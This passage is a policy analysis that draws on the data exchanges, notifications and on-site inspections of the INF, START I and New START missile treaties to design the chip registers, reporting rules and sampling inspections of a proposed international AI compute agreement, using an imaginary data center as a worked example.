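When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF memorandum, each accepted that it was "responsible for the accuracy of only its own data". According to the White House, signing meant accepting the categories of data and the inclusion of the data in the document. The Soviet Union could not later refuse to report training missiles, for example, but the United States had not accepted that the Soviet figure of zero for Postavy was correct.

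The START I analysis explains why signing did not mean agreeing to the other side's data. If it had, a government caught with a wrong figure could have replied that the other side had already approved it. Because the data were only declared, both sides could question them for as long as the treaty lasted.

START I made an exception for the number of warheads and the throw-weight attributed to each existing type of missile. The two sides agreed on these values because the treaty's limits depended on them. If they had used different values, they could have agreed on how many missiles a side had and still disagreed about whether it was within the limits.

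Compute data divide in the same way. Each government declares the number of chips at its sites, and others may dispute that number. The number of H100-equivalents for each type of chip is a conversion rate, and every party would have to use the same one. A treaty could therefore attach an agreed table of chip types and their conversion rates to site entries that only the declaring state has endorsed.

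That state would also be responsible for data it did not produce. American and Soviet officials counted their own armed forces' missiles, whereas most entries in a compute declaration would come from companies. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent because Congress passed a law in 1998 requiring American companies to comply with it. A similar law could require operators to report their chips and could penalize false reports, but the government would still have to correct any false entry with the other parties to the agreement.

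### Why detail helps even when the list is false

A government that wants to cheat can put false numbers on the list. Baker argues that forcing it to lie in detail is still useful, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Disproving a false national total would take knowledge of many bases, but finding one undeclared missile at one base is enough to disprove a base-by-base list.

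False statements can also contradict each other. Baker cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's investigation of a suspected secret reactor in Syria. Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the mineral was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the suspected reactor building was destroyed.

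Even the INF lists allow this kind of check. The entries for the nine American bases for deployed missiles add up to 120 Pershing IIs and 309 cruise missiles, which matches the stated total of 429. In the online copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, the launcher entries for these bases add up to 224, but the stated total is 214. The copy lists 62 cruise missiles, including 14 spares, and 31 launchers, including 9 spares, at Wueschheim in West Germany. At four missiles to a launcher, the 48 non-spare missiles need 12 launchers, which makes 21 with the spares. The 31 is therefore probably a typing error, and changing it to 21 removes the whole difference.

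Another mismatch in the same copy is harder to resolve. The entries for American shorter-range missiles add up to 170, but the stated total is 178, and nothing else on the list shows which figure is wrong. To find out, somebody would have to count the missiles at the depot in Pueblo, Colorado, which held all but one of the 170.

A site visit can disprove a list only if the entry for that site is false. If a state declares 100 sites and falsifies five of the entries, ten visits to sites chosen at random have a 42 percent chance of including at least one of the five, and twenty visits have a 68 percent chance. If the state leaves a site off the list, inspectors who visit only the listed sites may find nothing wrong.

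The argument also assumes that what inspectors find at a site was there before they announced their visit. An SS-20 launcher weighed 40 metric tons without its missile, so crews could not move one discreetly. Servers are easier to move unnoticed. An operator could declare 8,000 H100s at each of two sites but keep only 6,000 at each, having secretly sent the rest elsewhere. When inspectors announced a visit to the first site, the operator could bring in 2,000 chips from the second. The inspectors would count 8,000, and the operator would return the chips before the next visit.

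Those 2,000 chips would fill 250 servers of eight chips each. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If a crew needed 15 minutes to remove a server, six crews could remove all 250 in 12 hours, though they would still have to drive the servers to the other site. With ten times as many chips, the operator would need more than fifty crews and a convoy of trucks, which witnesses or satellites might notice. The borrowed servers would not have to work if the inspectors only counted them.

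Baker describes several nuclear inspection methods that would make this harder, including short notice, random selection and serial numbers. Visiting both sites at once would also defeat the trick. Serial numbers matter most for the list, because the borrowed chips would carry numbers that the operator had declared at the other site. The list therefore has to record which chips are at each site, not just how many.

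### The 120-day register

Article V of Scher and colleagues' draft would require each state, within 120 days of entry into force, to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility if it was not already in one, and send a register to the coalition's technical body. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and the interconnects that link them. It would include the interconnects because whether chips form one cluster can depend on how they are connected.

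The draft does not set a date that the data must describe. If one site reported on day 30 and another on day 110, a shipment between them could appear in both reports or in neither. The missile treaties avoided this with a single cut-off date, and INF included a line for items in transit on that date.

The register would also come much later in the process than the missile lists did, with states seeing each other's figures up to four months after joining the agreement. Scher and colleagues hope governments will prepare before the agreement enters into force. They want authorities to be monitoring domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents by then, and they suggest voluntary disclosures of major sites. Exchanging figures before signature would be better still, but a government may have no legal power to demand a company's inventory for a treaty that does not yet exist.

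An early list would go out of date quickly. START I was signed eleven months after the cut-off date for its data and entered into force three years and four months later. If the largest data center kept doubling in size every seven months, it would triple between the cut-off date and signature, and grow about 150-fold by entry into force. Parties to a compute agreement could exchange an early list to support the negotiations, but they would need a completely new one when the agreement entered into force.

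An appendix to the draft sets out a schedule that starts with the largest sites. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to account for the rest. The drafters expect this order to bring most chips under monitoring quickly.

This schedule fits poorly with the 120-day deadline. Owners of all covered clusters are supposed to have reported by day 100, but authorities would still be finding small clusters many months after the register was due, so everyone would know that the first register was incomplete. INF's negotiators did not face this problem because armies knew where their missiles were. A compute agreement could set a separate deadline for each size of cluster, so that a state that had not yet found a university's 20 chips would not be in breach.

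### A declaration for an invented site

The form below describes Millbrook, an imaginary data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100s in 12,500 servers. A real site of this size would probably have newer chips, but H100s keep the arithmetic simple.

| Field | Millbrook's entry | Model in the missile treaties | Does the operator have the data? | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of data | 1 January 2027 | Cut-off dates in both memoranda | Yes, if its inventory system keeps old records | Dated delivery notes |
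| Name, owner and main user | Millbrook Data Center; Company X; Company Y | Facility names in both; no model for owner or user | Yes | Company register, rental contract |
| Location | Latitude and longitude to the second | INF base coordinates | Yes | Building permit, satellite images |
| Site diagram | Three halls, substation, entrances | START I Annex J | Yes, in construction drawings | Building permit, satellite images |
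| Chip type and number | 100,000 Nvidia H100s | INF missile counts by type | Yes | Chip invoices |
| Status | 96,000 installed, 3,200 spare, 800 away for repair | INF spares; START I rule for submarines in overhaul | Mostly; repair firms have the rest | Shipping and repair records |
| Serial numbers | Separate file with 100,000 lines | START I data on individual missiles | Usually | Manufacturer's sales records |
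| Interconnects | Eight chips per server, all servers on one network | No close model | Yes | Invoices for switches and cables |
| Power and cooling | 100-megawatt supply | INF support equipment | Yes | Power contract, thermal images |
| Technical data | Each chip: 1 H100-equivalent, 80 gigabytes of memory | INF Section VI, START I Annex F | Yes, from the chip's designer | Published specifications |
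| Unfinished halls | Hall 3: chip number left blank | START I's blank | Yes | Building permit |

The form should be easy to fill in, since an operator needs nearly all of this information to run, insure and repair the site. The form has no line for what the chips are computing. The missile lists did not record targets either, but a missile's purpose was clear from its type.

Some outside records prove more than others. A building permit confirms that there are halls and a substation but gives little information about what is inside. The power contract is more useful. Scher and colleagues put an H100's consumption at 700 watts, so the 96,000 installed chips would draw about 67 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. If Millbrook declared only 80,000 chips, an inspector could ask why it was buying power for 100,000. If it declared 99,000, the missing thousand would account for about one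 megawatt, which could be mistaken for extra cooling in hot weather.

Chip invoices come closest to checking the count itself. The drafters propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, with international inspectors checking samples. Invoices would not account for every chip, because the original sales records for smuggled chips would name the wrong buyer or country. The drafters estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough to fill one to ten Millbrooks.

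Who controls the records also matters. If Millbrook were in China, the permit and the power contract would come from Chinese offices and companies that the government could order to confirm a false declaration. Nvidia's invoices would be harder for Beijing to alter because they are in the United States. If Millbrook were in the United States, all three records would be under American control, so Chinese officials would have to rely more on satellite images, their own intelligence and whatever inspections the agreement allowed.

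## Keeping the list current with updates and notifications

The missile treaties kept their lists current with updates every six months and notifications in between. Data centers change far more often than missile bases, so the drafters of a compute agreement would have to decide which changes are worth reporting.

### The deadlines

*The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification* (Thomson, 1992) counts 82 types of notification in START I, plus another 22 for inspections. Nearly all had a deadline, set in hours or days before or after the event. The table shows the main notifications. The INF deadlines come from the full text of the *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles Between USA and USSR* (1987), and the START I deadlines come from the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Notifications*.

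| Event | Treaty | Deadline | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list after entry into force | INF, START I | Within 30 days | Give inspectors figures to check |
| | New START | Within 45 days | Same |
| Regular update | All three | Within 30 days of the end of each six-month period | Correct the whole list |
| Change in a listed figure | START I | Within 5 days | Limit time to cheat |
| Missile moved between sites | INF, START I | Within 48 hours of completion | Match satellite sightings |
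| Deployed mobile missile relocated | START I | 24 hours before departure and within 48 hours of arrival | Match satellite sightings |
| Start of missile destruction | INF | 30 days before (10 days if by launching) | Plan inspections |
| Missile destroyed | INF | Within 48 hours | Correct the count |
| New site | START I | 30 days before | Plan inspections |
| New missile factory | START I | 90 days before the first missile leaves | Prepare permanent monitoring |
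| New missile leaving a factory | New START | 48 hours before | Count production |
| Forces planned for the end of the year | START I | By 1 February | Show where forces are heading |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) covers the New START deadline for the first list, and the Center also describes the 48-hour rule for new missiles. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) quotes the treaty's rule on updates every six months. The first six-month period began on the first day of the month after entry into force, so the updates described each side's forces as of 1 March and 1 September.

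Each side's INF update reported all the changes of the past six months and their net effect. START I required a complete new set of data each time, except that a side could write "no change" for some annexes. A complete set takes more work, but it can reveal a missing notification. If a base had nine missiles in the last update and its owner has since reported one departure, the next update should show eight.

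INF had no general rule for reporting changes because it allowed so few. It banned production, and neither side could open a new base. START I and New START let both sides replace old weapons with new ones, so the number of weapons listed at a base could rise as well as fall. Compute declarations would be more like START's in this respect, since data center owners will keep adding chips.

### What the deadlines were for

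According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, START I's notifications were meant to help each side understand what its satellites and other sensors detected and to help it prepare for inspections.

Analysts looking at a satellite photograph of a missile canister on a railcar could not tell from the image alone whether it showed a lawful transfer or an undeclared missile. A notification would give them the departure and arrival points, the dates and the means of transport. INF also required the missile's position at least once every four days of the journey, so analysts could check a photograph taken along the way. The journey had to end within 25 days, which stopped an owner from describing a missile as "in transit" indefinitely.

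Advance notifications gave inspectors time to travel. When a side planned to destroy missiles under INF, it had to name the airport where the inspectors should arrive and estimate when they would leave for the site. START I required 90 days' notice of a new missile factory, which gave the other side time to prepare for portal monitoring, in which foreign inspectors permanently watch what leaves the gates.

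If inspectors found an undeclared missile at a base, its owner could say that it had just arrived and that the paperwork was on its way. START I's five-day rule made that excuse believable for only five days, whereas with only six-monthly updates it would have been believable for up to seven months, since each side had another 30 days to send its figures.

Notifications could also help track changes that satellites could not see. When a New START party moved a missile from its launcher into storage, the missile and its warheads no longer counted as deployed. The U.S. State Department says that notifications of such status changes helped American analysts follow rises and falls in the number of deployed Russian warheads. The department lost this information when Russia stopped sending notifications in 2023.

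Under START I, each side gave a yearly forecast of how many weapons of each type it would have deployed at the end of the year. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed in June 1990 that the two sides would disclose these plans, but the planned numbers were not binding. A side that expected to exceed its forecast for any type had to give 30 days' warning, but it did not have to correct a forecast that turned out too high.

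### From 2,619 missiles to 2,692

The first INF list included 2,619 Soviet and American missiles as of November 1987. By the treaty's deadline of 1 June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles (1,846 Soviet and 846 American). That was 73 more than the list included, which might suggest that it had left some out.

Most of the difference arises because the totals included only the missile types that INF named as existing types. The memorandum recorded the 84 Soviet cruise missiles at Jelgava separately, but INF still required the Soviet Union to destroy them within six months. Adding the 84 gives 2,703, which is 11 more than the two sides eventually destroyed.

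Those 11 are the net result of larger increases and decreases. For example, the Soviet Union listed 200 SS-23 missiles in 1987 and destroyed 239, but it listed 170 of the older SS-4s and destroyed 149. A rise was not in itself a violation, because INF banned production only from its entry into force on 1 June 1988, seven months after the date of the first list.

The first update closed that gap. It was due by 1 July 1988 and gave each side's holdings as of 1 June. It had to include any missile built since November, and no more could lawfully be built afterward. It also named the places where each side would destroy its missiles. A side could leave out any base on the original list that it had already emptied and closed, and the treaty then treated that base as eliminated. Inspectors checked the June figures rather than the November ones.

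A compute agreement should follow INF and require parties to report every change as well as the net effect. If an operator ships out 5,000 chips and brings in 5,000 others, the net change is zero, but the other side would want to know where the first 5,000 went.

### What a notification looked like

New START's *Annex on Notifications* set out a standard format for each kind of notification. Format 3 was for changes in the listed data. The table shows its main fields, with an example entry for Millbrook, the imaginary data center with 100,000 H100s.

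| Field | New START's Format 3 | Version for Millbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Notification number | Country code, year, running number, format number | United States, 2027, number 31, format 3 |
| References | Numbers of earlier notifications about the same matter | Number 12, which announced the delivery |
| Item | Type and category, with variant or version if applicable | Nvidia H100 |
| Location | Name and coordinates | Millbrook Data Center, with coordinates |
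| Unique identifiers | One per item, with deployed and non-deployed items listed separately | File of 345 serial numbers |
| Number | Increase or decrease, and the new total | +345, new total 100,345 |
| Date of change | Day, month and year | 15 January 2027 |
| Remarks | Reason for the change, if necessary | Replacements for failed chips |

The form made some errors easy to spot. If notification 31 arrived straight after notification 29, the other side knew that number 30 was missing. The new total let it check that its copy of the list still matched the sender's. It could also use a separate form to ask for clarification.

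START I required only one notification for each event, even if the event changed many figures. Under the same rule, one message could cover a delivery of 345 chips. New START's form could record that delivery, since its field for the number of items had three digits and so allowed up to 999. The running number had four digits, so each country could send up to 9,999 notifications a year.

The United States and Russia exchanged more than 2,300 notifications in New START's first fifteen months, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), in *The American Journal of International Law*, gives a total of 25,449 as of 1 February 2023, the month Russia stopped sending them. That averages just under six a day for both countries combined.

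### The draft's 90-day register and 14-day rule

Scher and colleagues propose that each state send its first register of chips within 120 days and an updated one at least every 90 days after that. This is twice as often as the missile treaties required for their main lists. START I did require one report every three months, on retired mobile missiles, which were not part of its regular database.

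The shorter interval makes sense for hardware that changes so quickly. If the largest data center keeps doubling in size every seven months, it will grow by about a third in 90 days and by about 80 percent in six months.

The draft also requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad. The coalition's technical body must approve the transfer in advance, and inspectors may watch it. In a safety or security emergency, the owner can move the chips first and report the move as soon as practicable.

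START I required notice of such movements, but neither side needed the other's permission to move a missile. Under the draft, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so in principle Beijing could block a delivery to a data center in Texas, and Washington could block one to Zhangbei. Another article creates a presumption that transfers within and between member states will be approved, which makes a veto less likely but does not rule it out. A compute agreement could avoid this problem by requiring only notice.

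A notification about chips would also be harder to match with a satellite image, because a truck full of servers looks like any other truck. Analysts would have to compare the notification with invoices, customs records and the serial numbers of the hardware that arrives. The 14 days' notice is more useful for planning, because it gives inspectors time to reach the loading dock.

No deadline for reporting hardware would reveal a prohibited training run, because 100,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit on training compute in about three hours without anyone moving a chip.

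### Replacing 25 chips a day

Most changes at a data center would have nothing to do with cheating. Chips fail, and technicians replace them. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) provides some of the best public figures. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta attributed 220 unexpected interruptions to faulty chips or their high-bandwidth memory. If each of these had required a new chip, the replacement rate would be about 9 percent a year:

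- 220 failures among 16,384 chips is 1.34 percent in 54 days.
- Over 365 days, that comes to about 9.1 percent.
- At 9 percent, a site with 100,000 chips replaces 9,000 a year, or about 25 a day.

The true rate could be lower, since technicians can return some faulty chips to service. Newer chips may also fail more or less often than H100s. But even at 3 percent, Millbrook would replace about eight chips a day, more than the average number of daily notifications under New START.

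If each failed chip required one notification, Millbrook would pass New START's total of 25,449 notifications in less than three years. The roughly 25 known sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents would together pass it in about six weeks if each had only 100,000 chips. A worldwide stock of 20 million chips would pass it in a little over five days. There would be more notifications if technicians replaced a whole eight-chip server each time one chip failed and each chip needed its own notification.

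Computers could easily send and store 5,000 short messages a day, but dealing with the mistakes would be harder. If one message in a thousand had a wrong serial number, officials would have about five new discrepancies to investigate every day, nearly all of them innocent. A real diversion of chips could go unnoticed among them.

The 14-day rule is a different problem, because nobody can announce a breakdown two weeks in advance. Spare chips would solve most of it. Millbrook has 3,200 spares on site, enough for about 130 days. Technicians could install these immediately, and the operator could order replacements in batches. A delivery every two weeks would contain about 345 chips and need one notification, so the operator would send 26 notifications a year instead of 9,000.

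This works only if "transfer" means a shipment between sites, but the draft does not define the word. INF's definition of transit excluded movements within a deployment area, so crews could move missiles there without reporting each trip. A compute agreement could likewise exempt movements inside a declared site.

The failed chips would also stay on the list, because the draft counts them as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. If officials visited to certify this once every 90 days, Millbrook would have about 2,200 failed chips in storage by the time they arrived. Its declared total would rise to 102,200, although it could still use only 100,000.

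### Ways to report less

The table compares four reporting rules for Millbrook, assuming that it replaces 9,000 chips a year.

| Rule | Messages a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report every failed chip | About 9,000 | Important changes are hard to find |
| Report each time another 1,000 chips have left or arrived | About 18 | Up to 999 chips can leave unreported |
| Record replacements in a ledger | None between registers | The other side learns of changes late |
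| Report only new halls, new power supplies and bulk arrivals | A few | Chips can leave in small numbers |

START I offers a precedent for reporting thresholds. It required notification of a bomber's visit to another base only if the visit lasted more than 24 hours. For chips, the threshold would have to apply to the running total since the last register. Otherwise an operator could avoid reporting by removing chips in batches below the threshold, such as 900 on Monday and another 900 on Tuesday. Arrivals and departures would also need separate totals, so that one could not cancel out the other.

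If sites had to report departures only of 1,000 chips or more, 25 sites could each lose 999 chips, nearly 25,000 in total, without reporting any. A percentage threshold would allow even larger unreported losses at the largest sites. One percent of Colossus 2's capacity is 14,750 H100-equivalents, almost a thousand times the amount the draft allows outside monitored facilities.

A running ledger would keep all of this detail. The operator would record the date and serial number each time a chip entered or left the site, then send the entries with the next register. Millbrook's ledger would gain about 4,400 entries in 90 days, half for failed chips and half for their replacements. Inspectors could also read it whenever they visited.

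The operator keeps the ledger and could rewrite it the night before an inspection. To guard against this, the operator could send the other side a digital fingerprint of the ledger every evening. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one old entry would produce a different code. It would not prove that an entry was true, but an operator who wanted to falsify an entry would have to do so the day it was made, before knowing when inspectors would come.

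Notifications for new halls and power supplies are closest to what worked for missiles, because satellites can see the construction. START I required notification within five days of when digging began for a new missile silo. It also required a diagram of each new site within 48 hours of the notification that added the site to the list. A compute agreement could require notice when construction of a hall begins and again 90 days before the first chips arrive. If a satellite photographed a large, unreported new building with its own substation, the other side could ask about that specific building.

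Such notifications would miss chips that leave a few at a time, but the ledger records those, so the two methods work better together. Operators would log routine replacements and give advance notice of construction, new power connections and large shipments in or out. At Millbrook, that might mean 26 notifications for regular deliveries and a handful for everything else. Even 400 sites with 30 notifications each would produce only 12,000 a year, about six times New START's average, which a modest staff could handle.

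A yearly forecast would add little work, since operators have to plan halls and power connections well ahead. Millbrook's owner might forecast 50,000 chips in its unfinished third hall by December. If it later expected to install 80,000, it would have to give notice 30 days before exceeding the forecast. If construction fell behind, it would not have to correct the forecast under START I's rule, and the other side would see the lower number in the next register.

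## Inspecting declared sites against the list

INF gave each side sixty days, from 1 July to 29 August 1988, to visit every site on the other's list and check the figures. This baseline inspection period began 30 days after the treaty entered into force. Later visits covered only some of the sites. Inspectors of a compute agreement would also have to sample the chips within each site, because ten people cannot examine 100,000 chips in a day.

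### Sixty days in 1988

Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the American inspection agency's official history, describes how the United States built an inspection force in a few months. President Reagan ordered the new agency in January 1988. Early estimates were that it would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. By summer it had about 120 staff, and at times fewer than 15 remained in Washington.

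The Soviet list, updated to 1 June, had 130 sites and 5,439 treaty-limited items, including launchers and support equipment as well as missiles. The American list had 31 sites and 2,332 items. Each inspection team had up to ten members, at least two of whom spoke the hosts' language. The inspecting side gave 16 hours' notice of a team's arrival but did not say which site it would inspect. The team leader named the site at least four hours after landing. The hosts then had an hour to stop treaty items from leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there. The inspectors could stay for 24 hours.

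The first American team, led by Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley, landed in Moscow on 1 July and chose to inspect the SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus. The base commander spent about an hour going through a site diagram and the number of items at each place. Kelley's team then searched the whole base, finished in about eight hours and wrote a report in English and Russian. Kelley and the Soviet escort leader signed two copies, one for each government.

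INF inspection teams carried tape measures, a plumb line, portable scales, flashlights, compasses and tamper-evident seals. They could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a treaty item, so they needed to know each item's exact size. A team under Commander John Williams went to six Soviet sites, randomly picked one missile, one launcher and one piece of support equipment of each type, and measured them. Every later American team used these measurements.

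If something did not fit the treaty's descriptions, an inspector could ask the escorts to explain it. If the inspectors were not satisfied, they could note the problem in their report and request a photograph. An escort then took two pictures with the inspectors' Polaroid camera, one for each side. The two governments, rather than the inspectors, decided whether there had been a violation, and they could take the matter to a joint commission in Geneva.

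American teams carried out 114 baseline inspections, covering all 130 Soviet sites except the missile factory at Votkinsk, where American inspectors were stationed permanently instead. Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections. Harahan mentions no undeclared missiles, although the measuring teams corrected some of the technical data.

The two sides recorded 7,681 items, 90 fewer than the 7,771 on the June lists. Harahan does not explain the difference. Some items may have been at Votkinsk or in transit, and the Soviet Union started destroying missiles on 22 July, before the inspections ended. The missile figures exactly matched the numbers the two countries had destroyed by 1991.

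A match between the inspections and the lists does not prove that the lists were complete, because inspectors went only to listed sites. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the On-Site Inspection Agency, said after the baseline inspections that an inspection gave more confidence about compliance "at that particular site". He added that INF was not an "anytime/anywhere regime".

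### Fewer visits that checked more

After the baseline, each side could make short-notice visits to sites on the list, including those that had closed. INF allowed each side 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The quota fell as there was less to inspect, since all the missiles were gone after three years. Both sides used all 60 of their visits in those first three years. By 1992 they had conducted more than 850 INF inspections of all kinds, many of them to watch the destruction of missiles or confirm that a base had closed.

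START I let both sides keep and replace their missiles, so its inspectors had more to check than INF inspectors did. Harahan counts twelve types of inspection. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts nine, plus exhibitions, where each side showed the other its missiles and bombers. The most common type of inspection limited by quota was the data update inspection, which compared a site with its latest declared figures. Each side could make up to 15 of these a year. Inspectors checked warhead numbers on separate visits.

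New START reduced the regular inspections to two types. Type One inspections covered bases with deployed weapons, and Type Two inspections covered sites with only non-deployed ones, such as storage depots (US State Department, Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010).

| | INF | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-notice visits per side each year | 20, then 15, then 10 | 28, including up to 15 data updates | 18: ten Type One and eight Type Two |
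| Sites open to American inspectors | 130 | About 70 | 35 |
| Baseline inspections | Yes | Yes | No |

The drop from 28 visits to 18 overstates the reduction in inspection work. A Type One team did the work of two START I teams, because it both checked the data for the whole base and counted the warheads on a missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists therefore counts ten Type One visits as 20 earlier ones, which brings the total back to 28. American inspectors also had half as many sites to cover.

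New START needed no baseline inspections because START I inspectors had been visiting the same forces since the mid-1990s. A compute agreement would have no such history, so its first round of visits would have to cover every large site, as INF's did, before a small yearly quota made sense.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020) reports 328 New START inspections. That total equals nine years of both countries' full quotas plus four more inspections. The pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. Baker points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) kept inspecting nuclear facilities during the same period.

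*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls New START's small number of highly structured visits "a suggestive precedent" for data centers. The treaty's quota of eighteen visits a year would not transfer easily. It would cover most of the roughly 25 known sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, but less than 5 percent of 400 sites above 10,000.

### A visit to Millbrook

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes steps American officials or private auditors could take to check that exported chips are still where they should be. An appendix to Baker's paper adapts nuclear inspection methods to data centers. If inspectors followed these suggestions on INF's timetable, a visit to Millbrook, the imaginary site with 100,000 H100s, might go like this.

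At 8 a.m., ten inspectors announce that they have chosen Millbrook for inspection. By 9 a.m. the operator has to stop chips from entering or leaving. The team may arrive as late as 5 p.m., so cameras at the doors record until then, and the inspectors start by reviewing the footage. The operator gives them a map of the racks, delivery records and the file of serial numbers. Of the site's 100,000 chips, 800 are away for repair, so 99,200 should be on site.

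Two inspectors go to the exits. Under INF's size rule, hosts did not have to open small containers, but a server with eight H100s fits in a delivery van and a single chip fits in a backpack. To avoid searching every bag, the parties could agree to open only boxes big enough for a server. An employee might still carry out a few chips, though probably not 1,000 in one night. Baker also suggests watching the exits of individual rooms. Otherwise, after inspectors count the servers in one hall, staff could wheel some of them into a hall that hasn't been counted yet.

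Two more inspectors count racks. If each rack holds four servers, Millbrook's 12,000 installed servers fill 3,000 racks. At ten seconds a rack, the count takes a little over eight hours. Inspectors also look into the unfinished third hall, which should be empty, and check the building against its diagram for rooms the operator left out.

The other six work in pairs. They draw a random sample of serial numbers from the operator's file and ask to see those chips. If each chip takes five minutes, three pairs can check 299 chips in a little over eight hours. They then choose random positions in the racks and look for those chips' serial numbers in the file. Both checks are necessary because an operator hiding 10,000 extra chips at Millbrook could still produce every chip on the list.

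A criminal case shows why inspectors should not rely on labels. In 2026, American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount that the scheme involved replacing the smuggled servers with non-working replicas that had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. During an inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

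Avellar and Grunewald want the operator to name its representatives in advance, and inspectors to check their credentials and make sure the equipment works. Inspectors can also use a stronger test, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a built-in cryptographic key.

Inspectors can use power draw to check a whole hall at once. Suppose Millbrook's chips are split evenly between two halls. The inspectors ask the operator to run a demanding test on all 48,000 chips in one hall and measure the hall's power draw. At 700 watts each, the chips should draw about 34 megawatts. If 5,000 of them were dummies, the reading would be about 3.5 megawatts too low, which would be hard to explain. If 480 were dummies, the gap would be only 1 percent, and small differences in fans or settings could hide it. The random sample is better for finding gaps that small.

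The test would interrupt customers' work for as long as it ran, so the operator might prefer to measure one row of racks at a time. Reading serial numbers need not cause much disruption, because technicians can move a server's work to a spare before pulling the server out. If inspectors took 299 servers out of service for an hour each, the lost computing time would equal about 90 seconds of work by the whole site. But pulling a server without warning could halt a training run that uses thousands of others.

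Escorts would accompany the team throughout. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* lets escorts direct the inspectors' movements and decide where the inspectors stand to read a missile's identifier. Each side can also enter complaints about the other's conduct in the final report. Similar rules could work at Millbrook as long as the escorts had no influence over which chips the inspectors chose.

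### How many chips to check

Suppose 1 percent of the declared chips are missing or false. One chip chosen at random then has a 99 percent chance of being genuine. For *n* chips, the chance that all of them are genuine is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The inspectors want this to be below 5 percent, which gives them at least a 95 percent chance of finding a problem:

- 0.99^*n* must be less than 0.05.
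- *n* must therefore be greater than ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, which is 298.07.
- The inspectors need to check 299 chips.

The number of chips inspectors must sample depends on the share of bad chips, so it is almost the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with a million. It rises quickly as that share falls.

| Share missing or false | Number at Millbrook | Chips to check for a 95 percent chance |
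|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25,000 | 11 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | About 3,000 |
| 0.017% | 17 | About 16,000 |

INF's inspectors did not need such calculations because the two sides had 2,692 missiles between them, and teams could count every one. Finding a 0.1 percent shortfall at Millbrook alone would mean checking more than 2,692 chips.

The last row shows 17 missing chips, one more than the MIRI draft's threshold of 16. No practical sample would reveal a loss that small at a site this large. At five minutes a chip, five pairs of inspectors working without a break could check only 1,440 chips in 24 hours, which is enough to find a shortfall of about 0.2 percent, or 200 chips.

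Inspectors should also choose their chips from different servers. If an operator has removed whole servers, finding one chip in place makes it likely that the other seven in that server are there too, so checking them would take longer and add little information. An operator who instead took one chip from each of 1,000 servers would be easier to catch, because 8 percent of the servers would be missing a chip. Opening 36 servers at random would probably reveal at least one of them.

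Innocent errors can also cause mismatches. If one serial number in a thousand contains a typing mistake, a sample of 299 has a 26 percent chance of including at least one of these errors. Inspectors would therefore respond to a single mismatch by asking for an explanation and perhaps checking a larger sample, much as an INF inspector asked for clarification before requesting a photograph.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors visit the right site. If they visit 18 of 25 sites in a year and the false entries are all at one site, they have a 72 percent chance of visiting it. With a 95 percent chance of noticing the problem there, the overall chance of detection is 68 percent, and more visits would raise it more than larger samples would.

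### What the inspections would cost

Baker compared the burden of inspecting AI chips with that of the IAEA's nuclear inspections, which states already accept. The estimate has three parts.

| Measure | IAEA | AI chips | Main assumptions for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | About 2,900 | No more than roughly similar | 100 to 1,000 large data centers, few of them with advanced AI chips |
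| Items examined a year | 140,000, plus 25,000 seals | 58,000 to 580,000 | 2.5 billion chips; a violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year; 90 percent chance of detection |
| Lost output as a share of the world economy | 0.002% | 0.006% | A violation needs 10,000 chips; each check idles 100 chips for a day; AI chips generate the entire world economy |

Baker concluded that the costs would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar (less than ten times as high). Baker deliberately made several pessimistic assumptions, including a total of 2.5 billion chips, which is more than a hundred times Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million. With Epoch AI's count, the same formula gives about 4,650 checks a year worldwide to find a violation involving 10,000 chips.

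The number of chips inspectors must check depends heavily on how many a violation requires. If 17 were enough, inspectors would have to check about 2.7 million a year. Baker's optimism therefore applies to rules about very large training runs, and much less to a treaty meant to account for every small cluster.

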